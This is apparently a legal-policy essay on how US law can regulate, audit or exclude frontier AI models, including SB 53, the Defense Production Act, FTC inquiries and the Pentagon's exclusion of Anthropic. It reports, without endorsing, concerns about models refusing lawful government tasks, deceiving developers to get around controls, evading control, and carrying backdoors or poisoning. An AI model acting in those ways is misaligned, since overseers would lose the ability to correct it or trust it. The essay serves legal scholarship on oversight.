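Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. The second reason draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's decisions about what to show as its own expression. Sceptics reply that a model does not intend to communicate anything, so there is no speaker. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves decisions about what to show to an AI system is still making an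 expressive choice.

The argument based on the listener's interests seems stronger than the one based on the developer's speech. A developer can rarely predict what its model will write, so the output is unlike an ordinary editorial. But a student who asks a model to explain the Constitution loses useful information if officials block the answer.

### Prior restraint

A *prior restraint* is an official order that forbids speech before it is published, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The most relevant exception for AI is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works because he thought the possible consequences of wrongly allowing it were too terrible. The government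 dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The order against *The Progressive* concerned one article, which the judge could read. Suspending a model would block all its future output, nearly all of it harmless. The D.C. Circuit rejected the prior-restraint claim against the TikTok Act because the platform could show the same videos under new owners. A suspension would leave no such way to publish the model's output, although users could turn to a rival model.

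TikTok had offered the government a "kill switch" over its platform as an alternative to the sale. The same judges replied that entangling officials in a platform's daily operations "would raise its own set of First Amendment questions". The remark did not decide the case, but it should worry supporters of a shutdown power for AI, because officials with a standing power to switch models off would be in a similar position.

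Procedural safeguards could make such a power safer. Since 1965 the Supreme Court has required film censors to go to court quickly and prove their case, though it later relaxed those rules for permits unrelated to content. California's proposal would leave the developer to challenge a shutdown order while the order remained in force. If judges treat AI outputs as speech, the state might have to bring the case itself.

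### Dangerous function and expression

The government's best reply is that it regulates what a model can do, not what the model or its developer expresses. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let officials close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution, despite the owner's right to sell books. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is also acting, and it should not matter much that it does so by producing text. Even Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that officials can regulate AI speech, depending on what a rule tries to do and how it affects expression.

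The reply is weaker when the danger lies in the words, as with instructions for making a pathogen. In the TikTok case the Supreme Court noted that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose, so officials could not avoid strict scrutiny just by calling the instructions functional. They might still win, because preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a government interest can be. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court applied a demanding standard and upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even though the help was teaching and advice. Officials would lose, however, if their real motive was to punish a company's views, as Anthropic alleges about its exclusion from Pentagon contracts. They could not escape that limit by using informal threats instead of an order.

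How closely the order fits the danger would probably matter most. An order to block help with pathogens, or to keep an agent off other people's computers, leaves the rest of a model's output unaffected. Withdrawing the whole model also stops it from producing essays and translations, so even under intermediate scrutiny the developer could propose a better filter as a less restrictive alternative. The government would then need evidence that filters on that model do not work.

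## Duties to report and submit to audits

A government that wants to withdraw a model because its filters fail must first find out how well the filters work, and often only the developer has tested them thoroughly. Laws that compel developers to provide information are meant to solve this problem. American courts have long let officials demand information from a company without first showing that the company did anything wrong, so a general finding of danger can justify such demands more readily than it can justify harsher measures.

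### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, imposed reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register text (2023) gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

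Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports, without finding that any existing model was dangerous. He set numerical thresholds for the department to use until it wrote its own. A developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. A cluster running at that speed would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

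Developers had to describe their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself. No developer had to pass a test or delay a release.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for legal authority. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses this power to survey manufacturers.

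The bureau sent AI companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would say whether they planned to cross a threshold in the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a company that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

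The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. Such a small burden would have made it hard to challenge the rule by arguing that it had vast economic significance.

Critics argued more persuasively that Commerce was using an industrial-survey power to regulate safety. Most of the bureau's surveys cover matters such as employment, finances and supply chains. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America listed a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry. The AI rule, by contrast, would have required companies to report indefinitely on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The Mercatus Center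 paper also pointed out that the wider order grew out of worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with military supply.

Commerce replied that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, missile launchers, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It said the government therefore needed to know whether American companies would supply enough advanced models, whether those models were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons, Commerce said. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and "any directly related activity".

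Most of this reply seems right. A military buyer has good reason to ask whether a model behaves unpredictably, and the developer's red-team results are relevant evidence. The argument about adversaries is weaker because it could justify questions about almost any dangerous product. Commerce also hoped to use the answers to help ensure that developers had adequate safeguards, but it identified no power to order those safeguards. A court would probably have upheld most of the questions but been much more sceptical of an order to change a model because of the answers.

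No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, before Commerce had adopted a final rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could try to revive the reports without a new law. Section 705 also covers inspection of "premises or property", which gives officials a somewhat better argument for examining a model itself than Ball and Frazier's reading of the power suggests. But the inspection would still have to serve the purposes of the Defense Production Act.

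### Whether the same Act could stop a model

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Act's strongest powers to issue orders are in Title I, which lets the government give defence contracts priority. If the army needs a part that a factory has promised to a carmaker, the government can require the factory to supply the army first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, such as by reserving part of a factory's output for defence.

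At first sight, the allocation power could support a halt. Commerce's regulations let it issue an allocation order, called a directive, that makes a company stop or reduce production of an item. Government lawyers could also argue that switching off a dangerous model promotes homeland security, which the Act counts as national defence.

Allocation means deciding who gets something. An order to stop making one product can free steel or workers for another that the military needs, but an order that nobody may use a model supplies the military with nothing. The Supreme Court read the CDC's and the president's emergency powers in light of the words around them, and in Title I the surrounding words are about contracts and supply. The Act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential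 to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significantly disrupting normal distribution. A model that officials want off the market because it is dangerous would hardly meet those conditions.

If the military really needed a data centre, an allocation order could take computing capacity away from a developer and so interrupt a training run. The order would be lawful only because of that need, and a court could set it aside if it found the need was a pretext. Even if the order stood, the developer could resume training elsewhere. When officials threatened in 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, they wanted to make the company supply its model, which is much closer to the purpose of Title I than interrupting training is.

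Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the original Act also let the government requisition property and settle labour disputes, and that Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953. The requisition power was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills, but his lawyers called the Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. A president who took control of an AI company under the Act today would be claiming a power that Congress granted and then let lapse, which would be a weak position under Jackson's scheme.

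The Act is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during that time. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that the stopgap funding law Trump signed in early September extended the government's defence production authorities again. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the expiry date at 11 December 2026.

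Section 705 would expire with most of the Defense Production Act, because it is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If Congress missed the December deadline, officials would lose the basis for new surveys and the power to issue new priority orders. The lapse would probably be temporary, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times. The pending DPA Modernization Act would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bill text before Congress would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days.

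### State laws on catastrophic risk

State legislators can regulate AI directly, without relying on a law about military supply. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all respond to concern about catastrophic risk by placing duties on developers. The Californian law shows most clearly how that concern leads to specific duties.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

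- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activities of the federal government and risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from other sources.

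SB 53's duties apply without any official deciding that a model meets this definition. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. (The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of that.) Heavier duties apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The definition determines what a large developer must assess and write about.

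Since 1 January 2026, every covered developer has had to publish basic information about each new frontier model when releasing it. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments of each new model. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. This matters because a model could escape control or help sabotage a laboratory before its public release. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection from retaliation.

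The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or not following the company's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer can therefore be penalised for releasing a model that its framework rules out as too risky. But a developer can write a weak framework and follow it. It can also weaken an existing framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

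SB 53's rules on incidents have a similar gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
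- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after harm has occurred, and the fourth does not apply to deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which killed and injured nobody, could therefore fall outside the duty to report. The 48-hour deadline proposed by the Californian experts would be of little use for incidents the law did not cover, so a broader definition may matter more than a shorter deadline.

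New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with wording closer to California's. The act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

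Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous. Two earlier bills came closer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a similar prohibition. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

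| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | Replaced before taking effect | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
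| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To enforce a reporting duty, the Attorney General needs to show that a developer crossed the thresholds and did not file a proper report. To enforce the ban on risky releases in SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the state would have had to show that releasing a particular model with its safeguards created an unreasonable risk. Legislators' general findings would have been only background in such a case.

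In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. As with a trigger based on spending, this objection matters less when the threshold only determines who must answer questions. A developer whose harmless model meets the threshold loses some staff time, and the state learns that the model is harmless.

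Developers could still challenge some state duties under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court objected to a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, even though those reports went to the state rather than the public. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions on a contested subject.

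The argument looks strongest against a duty to discuss what a model might say, and weakest against a duty to report a theft of weights or a test result. Officials are generally safer asking what a developer did and measured than asking for its views. But a good risk assessment requires judgment as well as measurements, particularly for an event that has never happened.

### Who audits the developer

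The weakness of a report written by the developer is that the company chooses which tests to run and how to describe them. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent third parties from 2026. SB 53 has no such requirement, but large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company can comply even if outside evaluators did little, as long as it says so truthfully.

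California's AB 1405, as Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The agency would have published their details and given people a way to report misconduct. This would have helped the public find out who had checked a system, but enrolment does not show that an auditor is competent or asked the right questions.

SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it the same year, was more ambitious. The Attorney General would have approved private expert bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm from their products. This would have given developers a reason to submit to examination even if no official had found their models dangerous. The same incentive could lead developers to pay for lenient certificates, making it harder for people injured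 by a badly certified model to win compensation. The state would need to supervise the certifiers closely and withdraw approval from careless ones.

A private audit and a government inspection also raise different legal issues. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an OSHA inspector wanted to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm, and the owner refused to let him in. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, required a warrant. But OSHA could get one without evidence of a violation at that firm, by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria.

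Inspection is one of the clearest examples of a general judgment supporting a measure against one company. A regulator could decide to inspect every laboratory that trains models above a threshold, or to pick a few at random each year, and a judge could issue a warrant for one laboratory without evidence that it had been careless. The regulator could not use a neutral plan as a pretext for punishing a company that had criticised the government.

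In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police checks of hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court held that a business must ordinarily be able to have a neutral decision-maker review an official demand for records before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Court accepts less protection in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms and mining, but frontier AI doesn't have that history. A law on AI audits should let developers quickly challenge a demand before a judge, especially if auditors want to copy model weights rather than test the model on the company's own machines.

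### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Federal officials already have broad powers to question AI companies. On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Opening an inquiry does not mean the FTC has found that any of them broke the law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair competition and on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to file special reports for a general study, even if it is not pursuing a suspected violation. When it investigates possible violations, it can use civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, to obtain documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still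 refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

The agency had used section 6(b) on AI companies before, and did not have to accuse any of them of wrongdoing first. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies about how their companion chatbots affected children.

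The main precedent is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and a court had enforced the order. The agency later demanded detailed reports to check that the producers were complying. They refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in an opinion by Justice Jackson.

Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not". Parties bring their disputes to a court, but an agency with a duty to enforce a law has to be able to discover violations itself. If it needed proof before asking questions, it could investigate only the violations it already knew about. Jackson required that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the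 information be reasonably relevant.

The salt companies were not chosen at random, since they were already under an order. But Jackson did not limit his reasoning to companies with a bad record, and later courts have applied his three conditions widely. These conditions suit frontier AI well because outsiders cannot see most of what happens in a laboratory. A general warning that safeguards are failing across the industry could be a good reason for the FTC to ask each developer how it tests its safeguards.

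But Morton Salt does not give an agency authority over a new subject. The FTC's job is to protect consumers and competition, and no statute makes it responsible for catastrophic risk in general. If a company tells customers that its agents cannot leave a secure testing environment, the FTC can ask for evidence, because a false claim would be deceptive. It can also ask about weak security that is likely to injure consumers, because that may be an unfair practice. Questions about whether a model could help a foreign army design a weapon are further from its job, and a developer could reasonably argue that they are irrelevant.

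A company could also challenge the agency's motive for demanding information. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because she thought it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's social network X. The FTC appealed. An AI developer that had publicly quarrelled with the administration might make a similar argument, but it would need evidence that the agency was retaliating against it. Such evidence would be harder to find if the agency had asked all the developer's rivals the same questions.

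The FTC would have to prove much more to obtain an order against a model than to ask questions about it. To show that a practice is unfair, it must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For a widely used model, those benefits could be large. The FTC would then need an administrative order, a court injunction or the company's agreement.

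In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The FTC's order required it to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. That order depended on specific allegations about how Everalbum had treated its customers. The FTC could have asked every photo company about its practices on much less evidence, but it could not have made them all delete their models based on Everalbum's conduct.

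## Two rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government department that only buys software has more freedom than a regulator such as the FTC, because it can choose another supplier. In March 2026 the Pentagon went further than choosing another supplier. It declared Anthropic a *supply-chain risk* under two statutes, a designation that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The facts were largely the same in both cases, but a federal judge in California struck down one designation in August and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

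### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

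In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

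On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

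The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo on the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

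### What the exclusion covered

The formal determinations shut Anthropic out of government work but did not ban its product. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public, and it did not have to change the model, submit it to tests or take it offline. After the export order in June, by contrast, it took two models offline. Hegseth's post went much further than the determinations. Read literally, it would have stopped a jet engine maker from using Claude in its payroll office. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of his announcement.

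The formal exclusion still affected many companies besides Anthropic. The Pentagon's removal order required officials to add the prohibition to current and future defence contracts. The National Law Review explains that a standard clause forbids contractors to use excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

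Anthropic also relied on the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim, the only one Anthropic lost outright, because the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Truman had taken control of private mills, whereas Trump was telling agencies which software they could not use, and a president has much more room to act when the government is a customer.

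### Adversaries and manipulation

Congress wrote the first statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers in a global industry might slip malicious code into military systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress placed partly in section 4713 of title 41. A company excluded under the 2018 Act must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, notes. The definitions of supply-chain risk are similar but not identical:

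| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Products covered | National security systems | Specified information technology |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September |

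Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks, not a position a company takes openly in contract talks. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms, because otherwise the limits Congress put on the Secretary's power would be meaningless.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 Act differently. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with or without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and Katsas held that this manipulated the product's design and operation. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile intent,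 but he thought only section 3252 required such intent.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only subversive acts carried out by deception. The Supreme Court read the CDC's "other measures" and the president's power to "regulate" imports in the same way. Under the majority's reading, Henderson wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

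The Act's wording gives Katsas some support. "Any person" plainly includes an American company, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list. But if manipulating a design means arranging or controlling it, every manufacturer manipulates the design of its own product. Henderson's reading seems better because it leaves some suppliers outside the definition. The National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. It could also cover every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

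### The evidence about Claude

Michael's memo mixed general claims about AI with claims about Anthropic. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic answered the second claim with detailed evidence that the government did not dispute. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon approves it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin concluded that the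 only thing setting Anthropic apart was the Pentagon's lack of trust, which rested on the company's questions and public criticism. She found no "articulable basis" to suspect sabotage.

Lin may have trusted the Pentagon's tests a little too much. The International AI Safety Report casts doubt on testing before release, which makes the fear of a poisoned model more reasonable. But that doubt applies equally to models from Anthropic's rivals. A general finding of this kind could have supported stricter testing of every model the Pentagon buys, but it could not explain why the Pentagon excluded only one supplier.

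The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Judge Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

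The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this reasoning. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, and the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also counted Anthropic's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy as evidence of risk and cited refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

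Lin's order describes one such problem, at the CDC in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refuses more requests than the government version, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. This is weak evidence about how Claude would behave in a weapons system. Lin found that the two restrictions in dispute were only contract terms, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon. Katsas's concern could still apply, since Anthropic might train the restrictions into a later model. But the Pentagon could test that model and decline to install it.

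The courts therefore required different kinds of evidence about the supplier. Lin wanted a reason to think that Anthropic in particular might commit sabotage. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic could restrict its product and had shown some willingness to do so. Neither court asked how often Claude refused lawful military requests, which would have been a measurement like the ones Califano had for phenformin. The 2018 Act requires judges to set aside an exclusion that lacks "substantial support" in the record, which sounds much like the substantial-evidence standard, but the majority gave the Pentagon extra deference because the case involved national security.

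### Less intrusive measures

Under both statutes, the Secretary may exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth stated that none were, but Lin found no evidence in the Pentagon's records that anyone had considered an alternative. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which alternatives he had considered and why they would not work, and his six identical letters did not. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

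The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the D.C. Circuit in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude. It was also sceptical that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation. It reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence of growth because her preliminary injunction had protected Anthropic for most of that time.

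The government had a reason to want more than an ordinary termination, which would not by itself stop other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. But Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules can also keep a barred company out of many subcontracts. Excluding a company outright is nearly always quicker than a careful review, so if speed is a sufficient justification, the requirement to consider milder measures will seldom prevent an exclusion. Legislators could make the similar duty in California's planned shutdown power more effective by requiring officials to record, before they issue an order, which alternatives they rejected.

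### Notice and the Ralls case

A 2014 D.C. Circuit decision seemed to help Anthropic. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, examined the purchase, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The company had been able to argue its case to the committee, but nobody had shown it the evidence.

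In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Officials had to tell the company about the action, show it the unclassified evidence behind the decision and let it respond. The court did not decide whether Ralls's wind farms were a security risk, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that judgment. A company may therefore be entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence even when no court can overrule the conclusion.

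Lin cited *Ralls* when she found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it sued. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic Michael's memo first, the company could easily have corrected his mistake about its access to Claude. Lin also relied on the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 18 August 2026 about Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that, without a specific need for urgency, officials must give a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before they apply such a label.

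Five weeks later the same court ruled that Anthropic could be given its chance to respond after the exclusion. The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before it is excluded, but the Secretary can postpone this for an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth had found one. The majority accepted that finding, noting that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. It also held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a chance to contest them. Henderson, who had written the opinion in *Ralls*, dissented only on the meaning of the 2018 Act.

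*Ralls* can be reconciled with the Anthropic ruling because it established what a company must be able to see and answer, while Anthropic's case was mainly about whether that opportunity could come after the government acted. In the surface-mining case it could, but the owners there could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. Anthropic reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration on 4 June, three months after the exclusion, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

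The claim of urgency is also open to doubt. The Pentagon had negotiated with Anthropic for months, and it allowed 180 days to remove a product that it considered an unacceptable risk. The military did need time to replace Claude, and an immediate exclusion could at least stop contractors from building it into new systems. But Anthropic, an American company, received less protection before its designation than the same court required for a Chinese one. If a finding of urgency can reduce protection that much, judges should examine it closely. A developer facing an emergency order against its model would have the same interest in a prompt review.

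### Retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its views, even if they could lawfully end its contract for another reason. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had acted against the company, but they disagreed about whether it did so because of the speech.

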